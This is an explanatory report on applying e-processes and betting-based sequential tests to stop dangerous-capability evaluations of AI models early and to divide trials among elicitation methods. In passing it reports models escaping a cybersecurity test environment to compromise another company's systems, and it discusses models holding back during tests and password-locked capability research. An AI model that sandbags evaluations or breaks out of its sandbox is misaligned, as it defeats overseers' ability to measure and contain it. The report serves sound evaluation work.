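# Stopping dangerous-capability evaluations early with e-processes, and dividing the budget among elicitation methods

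## What these evaluations decide, and why stopping early misleads ordinary tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a pathogen. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, let it try many times, and count the successes. Each try costs money and takes time, so they would like to stop as soon as the count settles the question. Ordinary statistical tests do not allow this, because their error rates hold only if the evaluator fixes the amount of data beforehand. Statisticians have developed e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay reliable whenever the evaluator stops.

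### The tests and the decisions that rest on them

A model can behave exactly as its makers intended and still be dangerous, since an obedient model can help a criminal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats danger as a question of what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, and covers cybersecurity, the life sciences, and nuclear and military systems. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack, but biological risks are harder to test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing multistage lab work.

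Developers run these tests themselves and increasingly also bring in outside evaluators, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and private groups such as Apollo Research. These evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who can reach a model only through its ordinary commercial service may also face query caps, which can leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

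Dangerous-capability evaluations help determine whether a developer can deploy a model and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under this framework, and applied corresponding safeguards. OpenAI also showed the US government the models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners.

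A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability also has consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which a model sufficiently below the thresholds could keep the company's existing, lighter safeguards, with the final decision made by the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

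### Trials, success rates and elicitation methods

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. A language model normally builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted set of options, and in a long task one early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Whether a model can do a task is therefore a matter of how often it succeeds. A *trial* is one scored attempt under a stated limit on computing, and the *success rate* is the long-run share of trials that succeed.

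That rate depends on both the model and how it is used. CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. An *elicitation method* is one specified way of getting the model to show what it can do, and a weak method can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason in steps, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated the model was low.

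In this report's running example, an evaluator has three elicitation methods: plain prompting, an agent scaffold (software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps), and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The capability counts as present if any of the three has a success rate above 2%, the *threshold rate*. Even at a 2% rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

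Statisticians have studied the same setup in other settings. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) give the example of a drug company that could administer a treatment at various doses and times of day and wants to know whether any version works. At each step the company picks one version, called an *arm*, and sees only that version's result.

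### What a test does, and the two ways to be wrong

A statistical test checks whether the data discredit a claim, called the *null hypothesis*. In the running case, this is the *global null*, the claim that all three methods have success rates of at most 2%. Rejecting it means reporting that the capability is there. The *significance level*, here 5%, is the highest chance the evaluator will tolerate of rejecting the null when it is true. *Power* is the chance of rejecting the null when it is false, and it depends on how far the success rates exceed 2%.

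An evaluator might test plain prompting alone, with 100 trials fixed in advance. The usual tool is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null were true. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the probability of five or more successes is 5.1%, and the probability of six or more is 1.5%, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null only at six or more. If the true rate is 10%, the test has a power of 94%. If it is 5%, the power is only 38%, so the evaluator will usually fail to reject the null even though the true rate is two and a half times the threshold.

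It would be a mistake to report that outcome as "the capability is absent". Failing to reject the global null means only that the evidence for the capability was too thin. To claim absence, the evaluator has to reject a different hypothesis, the *presence null*, which holds that at least one listed method succeeds at or above 2%. Two errors are therefore possible. A *false alarm* is a report of a capability that is not there. A *false clearance* is a report of absence when some listed method does reach the threshold. The 5% limit in the running case applies to false alarms and gives no protection against false clearances. (The "false negatives" of Charnock and colleagues are a wider class: they include every dangerous capability that exists and goes undetected, whether or not anyone claimed to have ruled it out.)

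The two errors also affect different people. After a false alarm, the developer adds safeguards and delays that the model did not warrant, and users lose access to something useful or find that it refuses legitimate requests. The evaluator loses credibility, which matters the next time an alarm is real. After a false clearance, the developer may release the model with too little protection and face the legal and reputational risk, and the evaluator has vouched for something untrue. Most of the harm falls on the public, who had no part in the decision and may learn of the error only when they are harmed. This is a reason to set the limits on the two errors separately and to debate each one.

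### Checking the p-value again and again

If the evaluator instead checks the p-value after every trial and stops the first time it is 5% or less, the plain-prompting test rejects on one success in the first two trials, two in the first 18, three in the first 41, four in the first 69, or five in the first 99. Each of these results would be fairly surprising at a single planned look, but repeated checking gives the test five ways to reject by chance instead of one. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the probability that at least one of them occurs within 100 trials is 13.7%, about nine times the 1.5% for a single test at the end. If all three methods have a true rate of exactly 2%, their trials are independent, and each method is checked after every trial, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 36%.

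Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969, and Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) reproduces their figures. The table gives the probability of at least one false rejection when a researcher tests at the 5% level after every observation. Its last column adds the corresponding calculation for plain prompting in the running case.

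| Number of looks | Normally distributed outcome | Yes/no outcome, null rate 50% | Yes/no outcome, null rate 2% (running case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |

The yes/no figures are lower because counts are whole numbers, so a test with a nominal 5% level often has a real error rate well below 5%. (With a fair coin and a test for bias in either direction, no result in the first five tosses can reach the 5% level.) The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated the 50% case 10,000 times for each number of looks and also got 22.7% at 100 looks.

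The chance of a false rejection keeps rising with more looks. For a normally distributed outcome, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives 53% after 1,000 looks and certainty in the limit. This happens because a running total, measured in units of its own standard deviation, keeps wandering and, given endless time, crosses any fixed line. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) uses the old name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In capability testing, a false rejection is eventually certain only if the true rate is at the edge of the null, 2%. If the true rate is 1%, the count drifts away from the rejection line, and the chance of ever crossing it stays below one. But an evaluator does not know how far below 2% the rate lies, so the guarantee has to hold at 2% too.

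The problem is easy to miss because a chance dip in the p-value looks just like a discovery. In *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ly, Boehm and colleagues simulated 5,000 experiments comparing two groups with no real difference between them, and checked the p-value at each of 200 sample sizes. In 43% of the experiments, it fell below 5% at some point. In one experiment they plot, the p-value fell below 5% at the fourth look, then rose and stayed above 5% for more than a hundred looks before dipping again. A researcher who stopped at the fourth look would not have seen it rise.

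### Fixed samples and planned looks

The oldest remedy is to choose the number of trials in advance and test once. This works, but it wastes trials. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. The best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which checks the results against suitably strict limits after every toss, needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

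People also look at results early even when they have fixed the sample size. In Pocock's survey of the organisers of 40 cancer trials, 34 had specified the number of patients beforehand, yet 33 had analysed results along the way. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. To make this practice statistically sound, Pocock proposed planning the looks and setting a stricter significance level at each. Five equally spaced looks at 1.58% keep the overall error rate at 5%, as do ten looks at 1.06%. Other schemes are very strict early and relax towards the end. The protocol of a kidney-treatment trial, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, sets levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three analyses, and the two extra looks raise the number of patients needed from 546 to 560. Such designs became routine after American and European regulators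 endorsed them in 1998, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025).

When the plan will be followed, a test with planned looks is hard to beat. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a drug trial with 20 equally spaced looks. The planned design detected a real effect 86% of the time, while an e-process detected it 72% of the time. Under continuous monitoring, the order reversed. But the planned design's guarantee depends on following the plan. Ly and colleagues note that these methods require a maximum sample size, the number and timing of the tests, and a rule for dividing the permitted error among them, all set in advance. Later versions allow the timing to change, but the protection still ends at the planned maximum. If the results look suggestive at that point and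 the developer grants another two days of access, the test can't validly include the extra data.

Capability evaluations fit this pattern poorly. One agent run can take hours, so waiting for the next scheduled look when the evidence is already sufficient wastes time. Running those extra trials can also be unsafe. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Evaluators also change their plans as they learn. If they discover midway why a scaffold keeps failing, they will want to repair it and move the remaining runs there, so they can't specify in advance how many trials each method will get or when anyone will look at the results.

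## Stating the hypothesis: threshold, trial and list of methods

An e-process lets evaluators decide during testing how many trials to run and which method to try next, but they can't change the claim they are testing. If they could move the threshold or redefine "success" after seeing results, they could nearly always find a claim that those results seem to refute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, likewise advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For a capability test, that means fixing the threshold rate, the trial, the set of tasks and the list of elicitation methods before the first run.

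### The threshold rate

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a capability threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes the threat more likely to materialize. For a success rate, that level depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. With *n* independent attempts at success rate *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, an attacker who succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. To keep the chance of at least one success at or below *q*, an evaluator can set the threshold at p₀ = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*).

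| Attempts the attacker can afford | Chance of at least one success at 2% | Threshold that keeps the chance to 10% | Threshold that keeps the chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.21% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.02% | 0.14% |

By this measure, 2% is a lenient threshold. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once stays below 10% only if they can make at most five attempts, and below 50% only if they can make at most 34.

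Attempts can be cheap. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in March 2026, one long attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average. At that price, 50 attempts cost $500 and 500 cost $5,000. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so at a 2% rate it is also $500. As prices fall, the same attacker can afford more attempts, so a threshold that was strict enough last year may now be too loose.

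The formula assumes that an attacker who fails can try again. In practice, a failed break-in may alert the defenders and make later attempts harder. In biology, testing whether a protocol works takes laboratory time, so the number of attempts depends more on the laboratory than on the price of computing. Both considerations would justify a higher threshold than the table gives.

Another question is how success on a test task relates to success in the world. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from a risk model that names an actor, a kind of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They then choose proxy tasks, here "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver hacks a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. To set the threshold, they propose measuring how people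 at different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model. The model crosses the threshold if it raises the non-expert's score to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit on risk because they think that tying test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the field has. The 2% calls for the same caution. The calculation from attempts to successes is exact if the attempts are independent, but nobody knows how success rates on a practice system translate to a real one.

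*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set the threshold below the capability level that worries them, to leave time to prepare safeguards. If the evaluator chose 2% as such an early-warning threshold, the report should say that rejecting the global null means the model is getting close to the dangerous level.

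### What counts as one trial

Evaluators usually cap the number of *tokens* (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that a model may use on one attempt. Until late 2025, a higher cap seldom changed the result of a hacking test, because models got stuck early. For the March study, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI set the cap at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns, both far higher than usual. Software let the models condense their earlier work so they could keep going.

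The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The study had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

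McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model ran each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five runs, the researchers told the model after each submission whether the answer was right (or, in medicine, how good it was), and in the other five they told it only that its answer had been saved.

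| Benchmark | Usual token limit → limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated submissions | One long run → ten short runs, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (programming) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 65.7% → 72.0% |
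| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 50.1% → 78.4% |

The figures are averages over the models, and for the two large gains from a higher limit, the spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also contributed only 12 tasks. The two programming benchmarks already had generous limits, which helps explain why raising them did little. HealthBench started from a tiny limit and still gained almost nothing from a higher one, though repeated answers helped a good deal. The study used one simple scaffold, so a better one might have produced larger gains anywhere in the table.

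Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 if it did not. A hacker can often see whether an exploit worked, so a trial with feedback is a fair stand-in for hacking. Someone asking for expert advice usually has no such check, so the scoring rule matters for them too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

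A success rate therefore belongs to a method together with a compute limit, a submission rule and a scoring rule. The agent scaffold has one success rate at 2 million tokens and another at 50 million, so an evaluator who wants to use both limits should list them as two arms. The threshold also has to match the definition of a trial. Suppose each run succeeds 2% of the time, and the evaluator redefines a trial as ten independent runs, counted as a success if any run succeeds. The success rate per trial rises to 18%, far above the 2% threshold, although the model is the same and an attacker with money for 50 runs still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

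The hypothesis for one token limit sometimes implies the hypothesis for another. If a run capped at 50 million tokens proceeds through its first 2 million exactly as a run capped at 2 million would, and a success at any point counts, then the success rate at the higher cap can't be lower. A rate of at most 2% at 50 million tokens then implies a rate of at most 2% at 2 million, and the only reason to include the 2-million arm is that its trials cost less. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned in July 2026 that this reasoning fails if the model's behaviour depends on what it expects. A model that knows its budget may plan differently, as a person would with a day to work on a problem rather than a week.

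AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, treats a score that is still rising at the token cap as a lower bound. The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the cap until the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. On AISI's hacking exercises, that point may take many tokens to reach, since all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A trial of that task capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have had a success rate of zero for every model AISI tested.

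### Which tasks the rate covers

A success rate is also an average over tasks, so quite different models can have the same rate. Suppose there are 50 hacking tasks, each representing a kind of system that an attacker might face. Model A always solves the same one and never solves the other 49, while model B solves each of them 2% of the time, so both average 2%. If an attacker has to get into one particular system, equally likely to be any of the 50 kinds, and can make 50 attempts, they succeed 2% of the time with model A and 64% of the time with model B. If the attacker can instead pick any victim and tries each kind of system once, they are certain to succeed with model A and still have a 64% chance with model B.

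If the attacker can pick a victim, the evaluator may prefer a stricter null, under which no listed method solves *any* task more than 2% of the time. Model A violates this null by a wide margin, even though its average is exactly at the threshold. The drawback is that each combination of method and task becomes an arm, so three methods and 50 tasks give 150 arms to test.

The evaluator also has to say whether the rate refers to the tasks at hand or to a wider population of similar tasks. The US standards agency NIST calls the rate for the wider population "generalized accuracy", and has studied how to estimate it using 22 models and three benchmarks. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST cautions that the two measures can differ and need different calculations. The simplest choice for a test that may stop early is to draw a task at random from a fixed set for every trial,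 and to limit the conclusion to that set. Results from repeated runs on one task can be dependent. Running the easy tasks first could trigger a false alarm, because early trials would succeed more often than average.

### Choosing the elicitation methods

Each method on the list should correspond to a kind of person who could really use it. Plain prompting corresponds to an ordinary customer, and the agent scaffold to someone with programming skill and money for long runs. Fine-tuning corresponds to anyone who can train the model further, for example because the developer released the weights or someone stole them. If these people call for different safeguards, the evaluator can test a separate null for each of them. A single global null would be too coarse, because a success with fine-tuning would count as evidence for a danger that the ordinary customer does not pose.

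The effort each method needs also depends on the threat actor. In a framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer commits to elicitation with resources extrapolated to those of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on that criterion and asked what resources the developer assumed those actors to have. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the returns diminish. Even then, a state may have private training data that no evaluator can match, so they recommend lowering the threshold as a safety margin.

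The list of methods could become long. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes prompts, tools and scaffolds, as well as generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of a model debate each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

METR's 2024 guidelines give the most detailed procedure. They separate a development set of tasks, on which evaluators improve their methods, from a test set that measures the result. Evaluators sort failures on the development set by cause. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix for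 one kind of task may cause trouble on another. Evaluators should remove all the spurious failures, make a serious attempt to fix the rest, and then use their best-performing version. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote them.

If a spurious failure occurs on the test set, METR's procedure lets the evaluator rerun the task or count the run as a success. That is sensible if the main worry is overlooking a danger, but it conflicts with a limit on false alarms because it adds successes that the listed method did not achieve. If an evaluator reran every failure once, a true success rate of 2% would look like almost 4%. For a test with a 5% limit on false alarms, it is safer to make repairs on the development set and to specify in advance which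 faults, such as a server crash, void a run whatever its result.

If the evaluator repairs a scaffold midway, the repaired scaffold is a new method with its own success rate. The list can include "the current version of the scaffold", provided the evaluator settles each version before running its trials. The null then covers every version the evaluator runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

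No list of elicitation methods is complete. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, observe that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance further. In one case they cite, techniques including tool use and step-by-step reasoning raised performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times. They think trying to outdo any likely attacker is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and conclude that the right amount of elicitation "remains an open question".

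Some of the danger may come from the model's own behaviour in real use rather than from attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes "human-bounding" elicitation, which sets an upper limit on what people could get out of a model, from "generalization-bounding" elicitation, which sets an upper limit on what the model might do if conditions in real use unlock behaviour that the tests did not. For human-bounding, an evaluator compares the testers with the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists, but they can't match everyone who might work on an openly released model. Generalization-bounding requires the evaluator to consider, for example, that the model may be holding back during the test.

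In the running case, prompting and scaffolding address only the human side. Fine-tuning can help with both sides, since training may remove a model's tendency to hold back, but it can also fail. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied when fine-tuning works by training models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, then examining whether fine-tuning could bring out the ability without the password. Redwood Research also worries about more mundane failures. For instance, a model that learns to imitate human demonstrations may do worse than it would with a strategy better suited to its strengths.

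### The global null and what rejecting it means

Once the evaluator has made these choices, the hypothesis takes one line. Number the arms from 1 to *K* (in the running case, *K* = 3), and let pₐ be the probability that a trial under arm *a*, on a task drawn at random from the chosen set, counts as a success. The global null H₀ and its alternative H₁ are:

H₀: pₐ ≤ p₀ for every arm *a* = 1, …, *K*

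H₁: pₐ > p₀ for at least one arm *a*

Sandoval and colleagues write the same thing with sets. For each arm, they collect all the probability distributions under which that arm satisfies its own null, whatever the other arms do. The global null is the intersection of these collections, and the alternative is everything outside it. In the running case, H₀ includes success rates of 0%, 0% and 0%, rates of 2%, 2% and 2%, and every combination in between, and the 5% limit on false alarms has to hold for all of them. The global null is true only if the highest rate is at most 2%, so rates of 0.5%, 0.5% and 4% make it false even though their average is below 2%.

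If the test rejects H₀, the evaluator can report that at least one listed method succeeds more than 2% of the time, on these tasks and within these limits, and that the procedure raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when no method does. Rejection does not by itself identify the method or show how far above 2% the rate lies. It also does not mean that the capability is present with 95% probability. Suppose 5 of 100 models have the capability, and the test detects it in 90% of those and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 95. On average it will produce 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones, so about half of the alarms will be wrong.

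If a listed method really does exceed 2%, the later discovery of a better method does not change that. But if the evaluator fails to reject H₀, an unlisted method may still succeed. Even rejecting the presence null, which a claim of absence requires, would rule out only the listed methods. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. A developer can act on the new results only while it still controls the model.

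## Building the test for one elicitation method

For plain prompting alone, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most 2%. An evaluator can test this claim by betting against it with imaginary money, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 2%. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the more money the evaluator makes, the stronger the evidence that the claim is false. The French mathematician Jean Ville worked out the theory of such games in 1939. It remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023).

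### The betting game

The evaluator starts with wealth W₀ = 1. Before trial *n* they choose a stake λₙ, which can depend on every earlier result but not on the trial to come. The trial then produces a score Yₙ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the wealth becomes

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − p₀))

The stake must lie between 0 and 1/p₀, which is 50 in the running example. At a stake of 0, the wealth stays the same. At 50, a success multiplies the wealth by 50 and a failure reduces it to zero. A higher stake could make the wealth negative. A negative stake would bet that the rate is below 2%, so the wealth could grow on average even when the null is true.

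If the null is true, the expected score on the next trial, given everything seen so far, is at most the threshold rate p₀. This conditional-mean condition is the only assumption in the argument. It implies that the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the wealth can't grow on average, however the evaluator chooses the stakes.

An *e-value* is a nonnegative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. A *test supermartingale*, such as the evaluator's wealth in this game, is a nonnegative running quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, under the null, is no higher than its current value. An *e-process* is a nonnegative running quantity that is an e-value no matter when the evaluator stops.

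Test supermartingales are one kind of e-process. Ramdas and colleagues explain the difference between them and the more general e-processes with a bettor who plays a separate game against each probability distribution that the null allows, and who counts only the wealth in the worst game. The more general e-processes are useful for some complicated nulls, against which no single game can make money. A single game is enough to test one elicitation method against one threshold rate.

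### Why the evaluator can stop at 20

By *Ville's inequality*, if the null is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If the false-alarm limit α is 5%, 1/α is 20.

To prove this, suppose the evaluator stops betting, by setting every later stake to 0, as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The betting rules allow this, so the expected wealth after *n* trials is still at most 1. The wealth is never negative, and once it reaches 1/α it stays at or above that level, so the expected wealth is at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α by trial *n*. That probability is therefore at most α. The bound is the same for every *n*, so it also holds for a test that goes on forever.

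The evaluator stops and reports the capability when the wealth reaches 20. They can check the wealth after every trial, and can also stop for other reasons. Ly and colleagues list some reasons that would invalidate an ordinary test: the money runs out, an instrument breaks, or a sceptical reviewer asks for 37 more observations. The only restriction is that the decision to stop can't depend on future results. An evaluator breaks this rule by running 100 trials, picking out the one at which the wealth peaked, and reporting that peak as an ordinary e-value.

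Suppose the developer's access period ends when the wealth is 8. The evaluator can't reject the null but can report 8 as a valid e-value. If the developer then grants another two days, testing resumes with a wealth of 8, and Ramdas and Wang prove that the evaluator can switch to a newly designed bet at that point. If the evaluator continues testing after the wealth reaches 20, the wealth may fall back to 8. The rejection still stands, because Ville's inequality covers the highest wealth reached, but the current evidence is only 8.

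### The running case

To place a bet, the evaluator must guess what the rate might be if it is above 2%. If the guess is 10%, the stake is λ = 0.08/(0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.08, which multiplies the wealth by 5 after a success and by about 0.918 after a failure. These multipliers are *likelihood ratios*. A success is 5 times as probable at a rate of 10% as at 2% (0.10/0.02), and a failure is 0.918 times as probable (0.90/0.98).

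One success can never bring the wealth to 20, because it raises it to 5 at most. Two successes raise it to 25, but each failure reduces it by about 8%, so two are enough only if there have been at most two failures. Three successes raise it to 125, which 21 failures reduce to 20.9 and 22 failures reduce to 19.2, so three are enough if there have been at most 21 failures. Each further success allows about 19 more failures.

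| Successes | E-process rejects if they come within the first | Repeated check of the ordinary p-value rejects if they come within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 2 trials |
| 2 | 4 trials | 18 trials |
| 3 | 24 trials | 41 trials |
| 4 | 44 trials | 69 trials |
| 5 | 64 trials | 99 trials |

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the e-process raises a false alarm within 100 trials 2.7% of the time, compared with 13.7% for repeated checks of the p-value. With no limit on the number of trials, the e-process's false-alarm rate would rise only to about 2.9%.

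If the model shows the capability at a true rate of 10%, the logarithm of the wealth rises by log 5, or 1.609, in a tenth of the trials and falls by 0.085 in the rest. Its average change per trial, called the *growth rate*, is 0.1 × 1.609 − 0.9 × 0.085, or about 0.084. The test stops when the wealth reaches 20, whose logarithm is 3.00, so it should take about 3.00/0.084, or 36, trials.

The exact average is 43 trials. The estimate of 36 assumes that the wealth stops at exactly 20, but the last success multiplies it by 5, usually taking it well past 20 to a typical value of nearly 40. Producing that surplus takes extra trials on average. The length of individual tests varies widely, with half finishing within 33 trials and about 8% still running after 100. *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) treats log(1/α) divided by the growth rate as a limit for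 very strict false-alarm rates. This approximation becomes more accurate as α shrinks because the surplus, measured in log wealth, stays about the same size while log(1/α) grows.

This surplus, or *overshoot*, also explains why the false-alarm rate is 2.9%, below the 5% limit. Ramdas and colleagues regard overshoot as a minor effect in most applications. It is larger here because successes are rare under the null, so each one raises the wealth by a large amount.

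An evaluator can recover some of the loss with a method from *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024). Suppose the wealth is 10. A success would raise it to 50, but the test stops at 20, so the other 30 is useless. The evaluator can give up that 30 in exchange for a smaller loss after a failure. A success now needs to multiply the wealth only by 2. The expected multiplier at a rate of 2% must still be at most 1, so a failure can multiply the wealth by (1 − 0.02 × 2)/0.98, or 0.980, instead of the original 0.918. Fischer and Ramdas prove that the modified test never stops later than the original. But the evaluator has to fix the false-alarm limit in advance, because the modified wealth can't go beyond 20.

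### How much to bet

Maximizing expected wealth is a terrible way to choose the stake. At a true rate of 10%, it leads to the maximum stake of 50, which multiplies wealth by 5 per trial on average. But the first failure reduces the wealth to zero for good, and the first trial fails 90% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

The *Kelly criterion*, which the physicist John Kelly proposed in 1956, is to maximize the expected logarithm of the wealth. The logarithms of the multipliers add up from trial to trial, so over a long run their average determines how fast the wealth grows. If the true rate is *p*, the best stake is λ = (*p* − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)), and the growth rate is

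*g* = *p* log(*p*/p₀) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − p₀))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data distinguish one distribution from another. Ramdas and Wang prove that no other e-process has a higher long-run growth rate in this setting. Statisticians already knew that e-processes with the best growth give tests with the best stopping times as the allowed error rate approaches zero. Ram and Ramdas show that, conversely, one can combine a series of such tests at stricter and stricter levels into an e-process with the best growth.

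The evaluator doesn't know *p*, so the rate they bet on may be wrong. The table shows roughly how many trials it takes to reach 20 when they bet on one rate and the true rate is another, using the same approximation as before.

| Evaluator bets on | Multiplier after a success | Multiplier after a failure | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.969 | 184 | 47 | 19 |
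| 10% | 5 | 0.918 | no growth | 36 | 12 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.816 | no growth | 63 | 10 |

Betting too high is worse than betting too low. If the true rate is 10%, an evaluator who bets on 5% needs about a third more trials than one who bets on 10%. But if the true rate is 5% and the evaluator bets on 10%, the wealth tends to shrink very slowly, and the test may never reject a null that is clearly false. A bet on 10% increases wealth in the long run only if the true rate is above about 5.03%. In general, the growth rate is the Kelly rate minus the divergence between the true rate and the rate the evaluator bet on.

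The false-alarm rate stays within its limit even if the evaluator bets badly. A bad bet only lowers the chance of detecting the capability, so the evaluator can base the stake on results from earlier models or even a guess. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend simulating the test under several plausible effects before choosing a bet.

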